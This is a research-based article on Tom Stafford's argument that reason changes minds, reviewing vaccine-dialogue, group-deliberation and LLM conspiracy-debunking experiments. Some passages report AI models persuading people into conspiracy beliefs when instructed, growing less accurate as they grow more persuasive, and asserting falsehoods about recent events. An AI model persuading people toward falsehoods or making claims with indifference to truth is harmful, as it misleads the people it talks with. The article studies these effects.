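# Tom Stafford on AI dialogues and changing minds, from vaccine doubt to conspiracy beliefs

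## Who Tom Stafford is, and the dialogue experiments behind the argument

Tom Stafford is a professor of cognitive science at the University of Sheffield, in England, who studies learning and decision making. For more than a decade he has argued, in research papers and popular writing, that people respond to reasons more than psychology is often thought to show. The evidence for this claim used to come from older experiments about persuasion and studies of small groups. With chatbots, researchers can now have a program argue with hundreds of people and record what each person believes before and after. The best-known example is a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, in which conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. That chatbot ran on a large language model (LLM), a program that can hold a conversation after being trained on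 huge amounts of text. Stafford's own dialogue experiments began earlier and used simpler technology.

Stafford set out his position in an ebook, *For argument's sake: evidence that reason can change minds*. He announced it in a blog post, *for arguments sake* (2015), where he said it was close to 7,000 words long and had a new introduction on why psychologists and journalists both love stories of human irrationality. The book re-analyses classic persuasion experiments and summarises newer ones. On his *Books and projects* page, he gives his conclusion as "persuasion by reason alone can be a powerful force". He has continued the theme in a newsletter, *Reasonable People*.

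Stafford accepts that people are biased. In the slides of a talk, *Reasoning in groups, with human and artificial agents* (2026), he cites a 2017 experiment by Aiden Gregg and colleagues in which participants did prefer their own theories, but this preference was far smaller than their response to the evidence. Stafford blames experimental design for the impression that bias is the stronger of the two, because researchers who want to study a bias build the experiment to isolate it and so overlook the much larger response to evidence.

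### Why dialogue is the natural test

Stafford's interest in dialogue is based on the interactionist theory of two other cognitive scientists, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber. They argue that human reasoning evolved for exchanging and judging arguments with others, not for solitary thought. They published the theory in a 2011 paper and expanded it in a 2017 book, *The Enigma of Reason*.

Stafford (2017), in a review of *The Enigma of Reason* that shares the book's title, introduces the idea through a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards on a table show E, K, 2 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Most people pick the E and the 2, but the correct answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the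 rule and no letter on the back of the 2 could. Most people still get it wrong when the question is reworded, when they are trained in logic or when they are paid for right answers.

Reasoning is a poor tool for finding the truth on one's own. Mercier and Sperber think people use it instead to justify themselves to others and to assess the reasons that others give them. Their theory predicts that people will be lazy and one-sided about their own beliefs but demanding about other people's arguments, and willing to give way when those arguments are strong. On this view, bias divides the labour, because each side builds its own case and leaves the other to check it. Results from Wason's puzzle fit the theory. Stafford reports that most small groups solve it when they can talk it over, and that a member who finds the answer can generally convince the rest.

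Other specialists accept only part of this. In *The enigma is not entirely dispelled*, Chater and Oaksford (2018) thought Mercier and Sperber had made a good case for treating reasoning as a type of intuition, but still wanted to know how rationality within one person relates to rationality defined through interaction between people.

The theory expects people to reason badly when they think alone, so a fair experiment needs an exchange in which somebody else supplies the arguments and the doubter judges them. Stafford's slides describe dialogue as "the natural interface to human reason".

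To test whether a conversation made people friendlier to vaccines, researchers compare them with a control group, participants who do not get the persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in average stated belief between the two groups, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. A demand effect can look like persuasion. It occurs when people change their answers because they guess what the experimenter wants, not because they have changed their minds. A control group helps with this only if its members answer the same questions and have about as much reason to guess what the experimenter wants.

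### The vaccine dialogues

Stafford set out to replicate an experiment that Mercier co-authored, which linked it directly to the theory. In *Information Delivered by a Chatbot Has a Positive Impact on COVID-19 Vaccines*, Altay, Hacquin and colleagues tested a chatbot with no LLM on 701 people in France. Participants picked common questions from a menu, read scripted answers, and could then pick follow-up questions. The control group read 90 words of standard information from a government website. Among those who used the chatbot, the share who did not intend to get vaccinated fell from 36% to 29%.

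Several differences could explain the chatbot's effect. Compared with the control group, its users got far more information and spent longer with it. They also chose what to read and could ask why they should trust the researchers. In *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*, Brand and Stafford (2022) tried to separate the effect of choice from the others. There was already some reason to doubt that choice mattered. In an earlier study of genetically modified food, Altay and colleagues had found that a chatbot did better than a short description but no better than a page showing all the counterarguments at once.

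Charlotte Brand and Stafford recruited 716 adults in the United Kingdom in May 2021 through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Unlike the French sample, this one included only people who had said in Prolific's own questionnaire that they were against COVID-19 vaccines (479) or neutral about them (237). The researchers translated and updated the French material, had an epidemiologist check it, and then arranged it as 20 written question-and-answer dialogues of 200 to 500 words each. The dialogues covered worries about whether the vaccines were safe, effective, rushed, necessary, and made by people one could trust.

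Every participant read four dialogues. Half the participants chose theirs, and the rest got a random selection. Everyone first read the same statement about the researchers, which said that a research council paid for the work and that the researchers had no links to pharmaceutical companies. Before and after reading, participants rated five statements about the vaccines on a seven-point scale and said whether they would accept a dose.

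| Would you accept a vaccine? | No | Undecided | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose dialogues, before | 194 | 93 | 70 |
| Chose dialogues, after | 167 | 107 | 83 |
| Random dialogues, before | 189 | 95 | 75 |
| Random dialogues, after | 150 | 124 | 85 |
| Everyone, before | 383 | 188 | 145 |
| Everyone, after | 317 | 231 | 168 |

Refusals fell by nine percentage points, from 53% (383 of 716 people) to 44% (317), compared with a fall of seven points in the French chatbot group. Of the 571 people who began as unwilling or undecided, 93 moved towards vaccination, about one in six. Among them, 62 went from no to undecided, 25 from undecided to yes, and only six from no to yes. The totals imply that few people moved the other way, with two moving into "no" and eight out of "yes".

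Brand and Stafford had registered three predictions in advance, and all three failed. Compared with people given random dialogues, those who chose their own were no more likely to become willing to have a vaccine, their attitudes improved no more, and they did not rate the experience as more engaging. Refusals fell by more in the random group (39 people against 27), although the difference was not statistically reliable. These results are evidence against the idea that an argument must answer a person's own particular worry, but they are not decisive, because the researchers had written every dialogue around common worries, so even a random four would probably touch on something relevant.

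Reading time was a better predictor. The median participant spent four minutes on the dialogues, and those who spent longer showed a larger improvement in attitudes, but not a larger change in intention. Brand and Stafford concluded from this that the key is to engage people enough that they spend time with the information. In slides for a later talk, *Understanding the reasons for vaccine hesitancy* (2026), Stafford shortened this to "Engagement helped, not agency". The inference is plausible, but Brand and Stafford did not assign reading times, so people who were already more open to the message may have read more of it.

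The argument about information and trust is also indirect. Brand and Stafford found that two formats with equal amounts of text worked equally well. This suggests to them that the French chatbot had beaten its 90-word rival because it delivered more information, not because it was a chatbot. Openness about the source might have helped too, since both of their groups saw the statement about funding and motives, whereas the French control text was anonymous. They acknowledge that only an experiment that varies the statement could settle this. Many participants also used the comment box to thank the researchers for not calling them, or anyone, "anti-vaxxers", which hints that trust played a part.

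The biggest gap in the study is that every participant read dialogues. Without a comparison group that read nothing, or read about something else, the study can't show that the dialogues caused the nine-point drop. Some of the drop could be a demand effect, where participants give the answers they think the researchers want. They had just read four explanations in favour of vaccines from two named researchers before answering the same questions again.

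Regression to the mean, another alternative that Brand and Stafford did address, is probably not the main explanation. If researchers pick people for their extreme answers, some of those answers will have been extreme by chance, and the next set will look more moderate whatever happens in between. If this explained the results, the people who had been against vaccines should have moved more than the neutral ones, but they moved less. Selection also relied on answers that participants had given Prolific earlier, so much of any drift should have occurred before the experiment started, and 145 of the people selected as sceptical or neutral did say yes at the outset.

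One of the paper's comparisons makes its result look stronger than it is. Brand and Stafford compare a "16% decline" in their own study with a 5% decline in a study that told people how many others were accepting vaccines. The 5% is the decline in the number of people who called themselves undecided or against. In Brand and Stafford's data, that group shrank by 4%, from 571 to 548. Their 16% counts everyone who moved toward accepting vaccines, including 62 people who moved only from no to undecided.

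They also did not check who got vaccinated or contact participants again to see how much of the belief change remained weeks or months later. Roberto, in *Week 84*, an account of the talk at which Stafford presented the work in 2026, notes that a gap between motivation and action could remain. A later experiment with an actual LLM, reported in *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism*, suggests that the effects may fade. A conversation with ChatGPT reduced intentions to refuse a COVID-19 vaccine by 4.3%, more than a fact sheet did, but the benefit had diminished a month later.

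The remaining evidence is still useful to Stafford because people often treated as unreachable in public debate read several pages of argument, and a fair number reported a different view at the end. His summary in the 2026 slides is modest, describing attitudes among the vaccine-hesitant as "mixed" and "malleable".

### Dialogue for purposes other than persuasion

The vaccine study belonged to a larger project, Opening Up Minds, which ran from 2021 to 2023. The project's main chatbot experiment, reported in *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues* (Farag, Brand and colleagues, including Stafford, 2023), aimed instead to make people think better of their opponents' reasons, whether or not they changed sides. The team collected 183 conversations about veganism, Brexit and COVID-19 vaccination. Participants believed they were chatting with a bot, but a postgraduate student was typing,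 with help from a searchable store of arguments. Before and after, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether people on the other side had good reasons for their position.

This time there was a proper control group, which answered the same questions before and after chatting with a bot about holidays and weekends. Its ratings rose by 0.08 of a point, which gives an idea of how far ratings drift without any argument. Ratings rose by 0.35 after a conversation with one of the students, a statistically significant difference, although just over half of those participants did not change their rating at all. Their views of opponents' morality and intelligence hardly differed from the control group's. Farag and colleagues repeated the questions only straight after the chat, so it is again unknown whether any changes lasted.

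Two automated versions did less well. A bot that drew on the store of arguments raised the "good reasons" rating by 0.22, and one that drew on Wikipedia raised it by 0.23. Neither did significantly better than the holiday chat. The similarity between the two bots' results counts slightly against the idea that good arguments change people's ratings, because the Wikipedia bot was often barely on topic. In one exchange about COVID-19 vaccination, it said it didn't know about COVID-19 and moved on to typhoid, yet the participant's opinion of the other side's reasons still went up.

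Stafford's other line of joint work, with the computer scientists Georgi Karadzhov and Andreas Vlachos, is on Deliberation Enhancing Bots, or DEliBots. These bots join a group discussion and ask questions, without supplying answers or trying to persuade anyone. To learn what good discussion looks like, the three researchers recorded 500 small groups working on Wason's card puzzle in *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021). Each member answered alone, the group talked by text chat for a few minutes, and each member answered again.

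After discussion, the members' average score rose in 318 of 500 groups (64%), though those groups did not necessarily beat their best member. Fully correct answers rose from 11% to 33%, a large gain that still left most people wrong and is less encouraging than the account in Stafford's review of Mercier and Sperber. In 43.8% of the groups where at least one person finished with the right answer, nobody had started with it. Those groups cannot have copied a member who already knew, and their conversations contained more reasoning and more probing questions than those of groups where somebody did. A second attempt might have helped a little even without discussion, but Karadzhov and colleagues did not test this with a group that tried again alone.

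Whether a bot can improve such discussions is less clear. According to Cambridge Language Sciences' *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Karadzhov's first DEliBot produced a small but statistically significant improvement. In *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2025) then asked 20 groups to identify which of three paragraphs in a news article a machine had written, some with the help of an adapted version of the bot. Participants did better after discussion than alone. Those with the bot reached 57.4% accuracy and those without it 54.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, members of the groups with the bot participated more evenly and reached consensus more readily.

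Discussion also doesn't always improve answers. Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026), in *DeliChess*, applied the method to chess puzzles, which require longer chains of reasoning than the four-card task. Average scores rose after groups talked, but the group's score improved in only 157 of the 321 discussions, stayed the same in 50 and fell in 114. Gains tended to be larger when the members' first answers had differed more in quality.

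## The experiments in which chatbots weakened conspiracy beliefs

The vaccine doubts that Brand and Stafford studied were about something new, and many people had not yet made up their minds. Conspiracy beliefs are a harder test of whether reasons change minds. People who hold them believe, against the available evidence, that a secret, malevolent plot by powerful people explains an event. Many psychologists have thought that reasons have little to do with why people hold such beliefs.

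### The view that people need their conspiracy beliefs

On the needs-based account, people adopt conspiracy theories because the theories meet psychological needs. Believing in a hidden plot can make a frightening event feel less random, and knowing about the plot can make a person feel special or part of a group. People who are invested in a belief for these reasons may look for flaws in the evidence against it while accepting weak evidence for it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Conspiracy theories are also hard to refute because a believer can take missing evidence as a sign that the plotters hid it well.

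Mistrust adds to the problem. *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* (Conway, 2025) describes Pierre's 2020 model, in which people lose faith in official sources, often after a real or perceived betrayal, and then turn to explanations that meet their needs. A correction from those sources is unlikely to persuade them. Costello described the common experience in the Los Angeles Times' *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024): "People who believe in conspiracy theories rarely, if ever, change their mind."

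Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, accepted that earlier attempts to correct such beliefs had mostly disappointed, citing a pooled analysis of 273 results with an average effect of only about a sixth of a standard deviation. But they suspected the corrections were at fault. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people who share one may rely on different evidence, so a general rebuttal can miss whatever convinced them. An LLM can answer the reasons a particular person gives, which is one form of personalisation (fitting a message to the individual).

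### How the 2024 study worked

The two main experiments ran between January and March 2024 and included 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, recruited from an online panel of paid survey-takers. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained what had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, summarized the answer in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis left out people who had not described a conspiracy theory or who rated theirs below 50.

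The researchers randomly assigned about 60% of participants to a debunking dialogue, a conversation in which the chatbot argued against the theory they believed. They gave the model each person's theory, reasons and rating, and told it to "very effectively persuade" the person to drop the belief. The control group talked to the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. After three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, everyone rated the same sentence again.

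The persuasive effect was 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of about 20%, is a relative one. In the first experiment, the people who had the debunking dialogue started at an average of 83.6, and a fall of 21.4% took them down about 18 points, to roughly 66. In the second they started at 80.7 and fell by 19.4%, or about 16 points, to roughly 65. (The persuasive effects are a little smaller than these falls because the control groups' ratings also slipped.)

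So the average participant still thought the theory more likely true than false. The 20% figure is the average reduction in belief, not the share of believers who gave up the theory. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. That is a striking result for eight minutes of conversation, though nearly three-quarters of the treatment group did not end below the midpoint.

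### How long it lasted, and for whom

The most surprising result was how long the change in belief lasted. Costello and colleagues contacted the first experiment's participants again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant return towards the original belief. Even if they assumed that the people who were missing had fully returned to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points. That check assumed that 14% were missing, but about a third had dropped out by two months (529 of 774 answered), so the two-month result is less secure than the 10-day result.

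The dialogues reduced belief less among the most committed participants. Among people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview, the effect was 5.8 points, with a margin of error from almost zero to 11. Among the tenth of participants who endorsed nearly every conspiracy theory on a list of 15, it was 9.1 points. The needs-based account would predict that the effect would be weaker in these groups, but not that it would persist. Belief in politically charged theories also fell, by 10.6 points for fraud in the 2020 US election and 11.8 for COVID-19.

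Average belief in other well-known conspiracy theories, which the conversation had not covered, also fell by 3.1 points after a debunking dialogue, while it rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Two months later, average belief in the debunking group was still 2.5 points below its starting level.

All of these results are self-reports, so they don't show whether people acted differently afterward. Participants said they would be more willing to ignore or argue with people who shared their old theory. The researchers also tried to measure behavior by offering each person a petition to sign against their theory, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the petitions badly. A believer in hidden aliens got one calling for more government openness about aliens. Independent raters judged that only about half of the petitions opposed the theory, and the researchers dropped the measure.

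A professional fact-checker assessed 128 of the model's claims from a sample of conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. About 1% of participants had named conspiracies that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. The dialogues did not significantly reduce belief in these, but the estimate is very rough because so few people named them. The method itself does not guarantee accuracy. In a later experiment, reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a chatbot instructed to argue for conspiracy theories raised belief in them.

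### Which ingredient did the work

A three-round chat with an LLM combines evidence with politeness, fluency, length and whatever authority people grant to a machine. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tried to separate the effects of these. In its first experiment, 1,290 conspiracy believers talked to GPT-4 in one of eight versions of the study, seven of which changed one feature of the original.

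| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original debunking dialogue | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model told to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Rated sentence left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Belief rated before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 |
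| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the removal of evidence and reasoning made a clear difference. The model still told people that their theory was false, but it used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking them to think of the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. In an earlier version of *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, the researchers described the result of these conversations as a "null effect". The current version reports a 3.8-point drop in belief, which is small but statistically distinguishable from zero. Some of that drop may be ordinary drift, since this experiment had no control group and belief fell by 1.4 points in the control group of their next experiment.

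The table also bears on demand effects. Telling participants what the AI was trying to do should have strengthened any such effect, but their ratings fell slightly less. Another worry was that people were conceding a detail while keeping the theory, but their ratings fell just as far when the rated sentence left out their own evidence.

However, with this many participants, Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the original effect, so rapport or a neutral manner could have added a few points without being detected. The instruction to avoid evidence also removed several things at once, including sources and precise detail, so the experiment can't show which kind of fact matters. The brief version had about half as many words and did no worse, which doesn't fit well with Brand and Stafford's suggestion that time spent with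 the information is the key.

Their second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was needed. The full dialogue lowered average belief from 80.5 to 65.9. A single message answering the participant's stated reasons lowered it by 11.8 points, an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect.

Back-and-forth was therefore not essential. This still fits Mercier and Sperber's theory, because one message that answers a person's own arguments gives them somebody else's reasons to judge. The findings fit less well with the idea that conspiracy beliefs are social commitments or signals to a group, not attempts to find the truth. Costello and colleagues cite Mercier's 2020 work among accounts that take this view. In their data, even people who said most of their friends and family agreed with the conspiracy theory moved about 7 points more than the control group.

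### Does it matter that the arguer is a machine?

People might yield to a chatbot because they see it as neutral, or because admitting doubt to a machine doesn't hurt their pride. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", though all of them talked to GPT-4o. About half discussed a conspiracy theory, and the rest discussed some other belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim.

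Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 10 points and in the other claims by 5, and the label made no significant difference to either. The deception only partly worked. In the expert group, 45% wrote comments that clearly treated their partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Results were similar when Boissin and colleagues left out the participants who suspected an AI.

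A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), got a different answer in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. Participants debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot introduced either as an AI or as a person, such as a journalist. The researchers expected the AI label to help, but belief fell by 7 points under that label and by about 13 under the human one. It hardly changed in the control group. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom.

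The size of that gap is uncertain. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and people who found the arguments unconvincing may have been quicker to suspect a bot. The excluded people did resemble the rest in age, education and initial belief. Whichever result is right, neither team found that people deferred to the machine because it was a machine. The study by Ballot and colleagues is also a useful replication, because Costello, Pennycook and Rand worked on most of the other positive studies.

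### Prejudice and breaking news

Belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories should be especially hard to change if identity and prejudice protect beliefs from evidence. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a report for the Anti-Defamation League, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six such theories. One group had a debunking dialogue with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A second group discussed working from home. A third had the same chat as the second, then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

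That bare message is a better test for demand effects than a chat about cats and dogs, because it makes the researchers' opinion clear without giving reasons. The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the ordinary control and by 9.3 points more than the message, so disapproval alone accounted for about 4 points. Most of the effect seems to depend on the arguments, though people may feel more obliged to a chatbot that has argued with them patiently than to a curt warning.

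The reasons people gave for their beliefs also fit the case for personalisation. Of the claims participants made in support of the "Great Replacement", the theory of a plot to replace white populations, 60% were each made by only one person, so a standard leaflet would have missed most of them.

The effect faded more here than in 2024. Average belief in the debunking group fell from 82.3 to 67.4, and had risen to 70.3 about five weeks later. Four-fifths of the drop seems to have lasted, but the control group's belief had also declined by then. Rabb and colleagues estimated that 49% of the effect remained, using a method that tracks how much of each person's immediate change persisted.

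The researchers had also hoped to improve attitudes towards Jews. The dialogue made no significant difference to these attitudes across the whole sample, but among the 266 people who began with an unfavourable view, it raised ratings of Jews by 7.3 points out of 100 compared with the control group. As in the original study, the effect on conspiracy belief was smaller for the participants most inclined to believe in conspiracies.

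If chatbots weaken conspiracy beliefs by supplying facts, they should be less effective just after an event, when few facts are known. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 believers) and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 believers). Debunking dialogues with Google's Gemini models reduced belief by about 7 points in both cases compared with an unrelated chat. They also reduced belief by about 6 points more than a fact-checked list of 15 items about the event did.

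The effect was roughly half the size of those in 2024, as one would expect if evidence matters. It persisted in the Trump case, even though almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives. There the model relied less on facts and more on urging caution. Pointing out that a claim has no support yet is still an argument, so this doesn't contradict the results from *Just the Facts*, though it does stretch the meaning of "facts". The model also made mistakes about recent events. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, it told people that he had not been murdered.

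The dialogues had mixed effects on later beliefs about other events. People who had discussed the first attempt to assassinate Trump were less inclined to see a cover-up in the second attempt two months later. A debunking dialogue about Kirk made no difference to beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan the following month.

### Weak and null results

Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, built a chatbot that asked believers about their reasons and doubts but offered no facts. Belief weakened, but no more than it did among people who wrote down their reasons or reservations without a chatbot. Ratings of ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, fell by about as much after the same kind of reflection. The limited effect of a chatbot that offered no facts is consistent with *Just the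 Facts*.

The most conspiracy-minded participants did not change at all. Meyer and colleagues also warn that agreeing with a theory in a survey doesn't mean someone is heavily invested in it. This is a fair criticism of the whole literature, because a person who rates a theory about President Kennedy's death at 80 may have given it little thought before the survey.

Conway found no shift when ChatGPT challenged claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The median change was zero, both for the 15 people who had that conversation and for 10 others who debated the best genre of music. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Costello and colleagues reported for the same theory.

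The participants in *Just the Facts* signed up without knowing that the subject was conspiracy theories, so the studies did not simply attract people who wanted their beliefs challenged. The participants were, however, all willing to fill in surveys for money. In a small additional test for the 2024 paper, Costello and colleagues recruited people through a different supplier, whose panel is less practised and less attentive. Belief fell by 11 points among the 101 believers who passed the screening, but the test had no control group.

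Outside the laboratory, people have to choose to talk to the chatbot. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) reports on visitors to a public version that the researchers put online. After the conversation, 61% were less certain of the theory they had described, 23% had not changed and 17% were more certain. There was no control group, and some visitors were plainly joking. The visitors were also far from typical believers, since 68% leaned towards the Democrats and more had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. About a third of those who finished refused to share their data, and Dollman points out that researchers would most want to study people that suspicious.

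## Stafford's case that persuasive chatbots are good news

A debunking chatbot will do little good in ordinary life if people dislike talking to it. Pennycook, one of the three researchers behind the 2024 conspiracy study, discussed the work on physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, in the episode *Gordon Pennycook on Unthinkingness, Conspiracies, and What to Do About Them* (2025). In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford recommended the interview and highlighted Pennycook's point that people usually like being debunked by the chatbot and don't get angry with it. Stafford wrote that he had missed this in the papers and that it "seems really important".

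Stafford made the remark briefly, in a list of recommendations, and didn't assess the study's methods or the size of its effect. He set out his views on persuasive chatbots more fully in newsletter posts about other experiments on elections, British politics, propaganda and advertising. Applying those views to conspiracy beliefs is an inference, though not a large one.

### The argument and the two studies behind it

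Stafford's main statement of his position is *Language models are persuasive*, a December 2025 post whose full title adds "and that's a good thing". Two large studies of political persuasion, with some researchers in common, had appeared in *Nature* and *Science* the week before.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether conversations with chatbots changed voters' preferences in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment took place during the 2024 contest between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. The conversations shifted the preferences of both candidates' supporters by what Stafford calls a small amount, even though these voters were thought to be impossible to persuade. According to an automated analysis of the conversations, the models relied most on politeness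 and on facts and evidence.

Stafford acknowledges that this is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers had told the models to make a respectful case based on arguments. The analysis also counted how often the models used each tactic, so it doesn't show which tactic worked.

The *Science* paper is better suited to that question. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 UK adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues. They told the models to follow different strategies. Some came from psychology, such as moral reframing, which means presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, a campaigning technique built on long, sympathetic conversations about personal experience. Other instructions were to argue as in a parliamentary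 debate, show that other people agree, use every strategy at once, or just be persuasive.

The instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best. Conversations that contained more information were more persuasive, whichever strategy the model was following.

Stafford at first wrote that the researchers had measured persuasion as the change in each person's answers. After a reader, Jan Zilinsky, questioned this, Stafford added a correction from Ben Tappin, one of the researchers. They had compared the final answers of people who had the persuasive conversation with those of a control group, and had used the earlier answers only to make the estimate more precise. The correction strengthens the evidence, because a control group accounts for ordinary drift in opinion.

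Stafford's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Chatbots change people's minds mainly by giving them facts and arguments.
2. People change each other's minds in the same way.
3. So the studies are good news about human reason, and chatbots have no special power over it. What is new is that conversation, which used to need a person on the other side, can now happen on a huge scale.

The comparison of strategies is good evidence for the first premise. The finding about information is a little weaker, because conversations with more facts may also differ in other ways, such as coming from a more capable model.

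The second premise gets less direct support, since both studies are about what chatbots do. Stafford's own research with Christine de Kock and Andreas Vlachos complicates it. They studied 213 disagreements between Wikipedia editors, half of which escalated, and graded the arguments on a scale from name-calling to refuting an opponent's central point. According to Stafford's slides, the level of argument correlated only weakly with whether the editors settled the dispute, and disputes that escalated also contained plenty of high-level arguments. In disputes that didn't escalate, editors moved more between different arguments and made more attempts to coordinate, such as asking questions, conceding a point or suggesting a compromise. Editors can settle a dispute without changing their minds, so this doesn't refute the premise, but it does suggest that people who argue well also cooperate a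 good deal, in ways that counting facts wouldn't measure.

Stafford writes that "Dialogue is more persuasive than broadcast", but he also says that the models didn't clearly outperform a fixed message, which is not quite consistent. In the conspiracy research, a single tailored message had most of the effect of a full conversation, a result that falls between his two claims. The novelty may be that a program can write a tailored reply to each of millions of people at almost no cost, whether or not they answer back.

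Stafford also doubted that models could reach "superhuman" levels of persuasion. Six months later, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that models could beat skilled and well-paid human persuaders, a report Stafford called compelling. The models had the advantage because they supplied more information quickly, according to the passage quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*. Stafford therefore underestimated how persuasive models are, but the result fits his account of how they persuade.

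### Whether people weigh the facts or are impressed by them

Someone who changes their mind after hearing a lot of facts may have judged that the facts support the conclusion, or may just have been impressed by how many there were. Either would produce the pattern that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found, because the amount of information, rather than its quality, predicted persuasion.

In a side note, Stafford discusses a less comfortable result from the same study, that the more advanced and more persuasive models were less likely to be accurate. However, inaccuracy did not correlate with persuasive effect, and telling a model to persuade people regardless of the truth did not make it more persuasive. The researchers considered this compatible with inaccuracy being a side effect of whatever makes a model more persuasive, rather than a cause of its persuasiveness. For instance, a model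 pushed to produce more and more claims might run out of sound ones.

Stafford accepts this reading and compares it to the formal definition of "bullshit", which is talk chosen for how it sounds by a speaker who doesn't care whether it is true. He adds that people talk this way too.

Dishonesty did not make the models more persuasive, which is reassuring. But less accurate conversations were apparently just as persuasive as accurate ones, which casts doubt on the claim that people were weighing the evidence. If participants had been good at telling sound claims from unsound ones, inaccuracy should have made the models less persuasive. Perhaps many of the errors were minor, such as a wrong date in an otherwise fair argument. The simpler explanation is that people treated true and false claims much alike within a single conversation.

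It is reasonable to move a few points towards a source that seems well informed, since nobody can check a statistic about housing policy in the middle of a chat. Stafford similarly says that participants came to these conversations trusting the model, or at least willing to give it the benefit of the doubt. On this view, much of the reasoning is deciding whom to believe. In a reserve slide from his 2026 talk, he applies the same idea to fact-checking, which he describes as an intervention in a "reputational system" and not in behaviour. But these experiments can't test whether people choose their sources well, because the researchers chose the source for them.

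The conspiracy studies help a little to explain why chatbots persuade people. The chatbot that Costello and colleagues told to avoid evidence did badly, so people needed to hear something that at least resembled a reason. The brief version did well, which makes it less likely that the sheer amount of text persuaded them.

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, a chatbot arguing for conspiracy theories became far less effective when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. The instruction left the chatbot with little to say, because few true facts support a false theory, so the result doesn't show that people prefer the truth. It is evidence for another of Stafford's claims, that the advantage lies with whoever has the facts on their side, but only where something keeps the persuader honest.

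A direct test of Stafford's reading would hold the number of factual claims constant and vary how well they support the conclusion. If good arguments then persuaded people much more than equally detailed bad ones, that would be strong evidence for his reading. Comparing many facts with few, or facts with stories, can't establish whether he is right.

### Two kinds of personalisation

Stafford also counts the weak effect of personalisation as good news. If chatbots succeeded by working out each person's psychological weak points, their success would be little evidence that people are reasonable. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that tailoring the message to the individual made a small difference, and Stafford notes that other studies have found a small effect or none.

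Yet Costello and colleagues built their debunking dialogues around each believer's own reasons. Their strong results are puzzling if personalisation hardly matters.

Distinguishing two kinds of personalisation mostly resolves the puzzle. Stafford is mainly sceptical of personalising by traits, where a campaign uses someone's age, politics or personality to guess which message will appeal to them. A debater instead personalises by reasons, listening to what someone says in support of a belief and then answering it.

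Stafford's best evidence comes from replotting the data in a paper that had warned that AI could create a "manipulation machine" by writing adverts to suit people's personalities. People varied enormously in how persuasive they found the adverts, and the adverts themselves varied less, but still considerably. Matching an advert to someone's personality made by far the smallest difference. Stafford grants that such a system could work on a large scale, but questions whether such a small effect amounts to manipulation.

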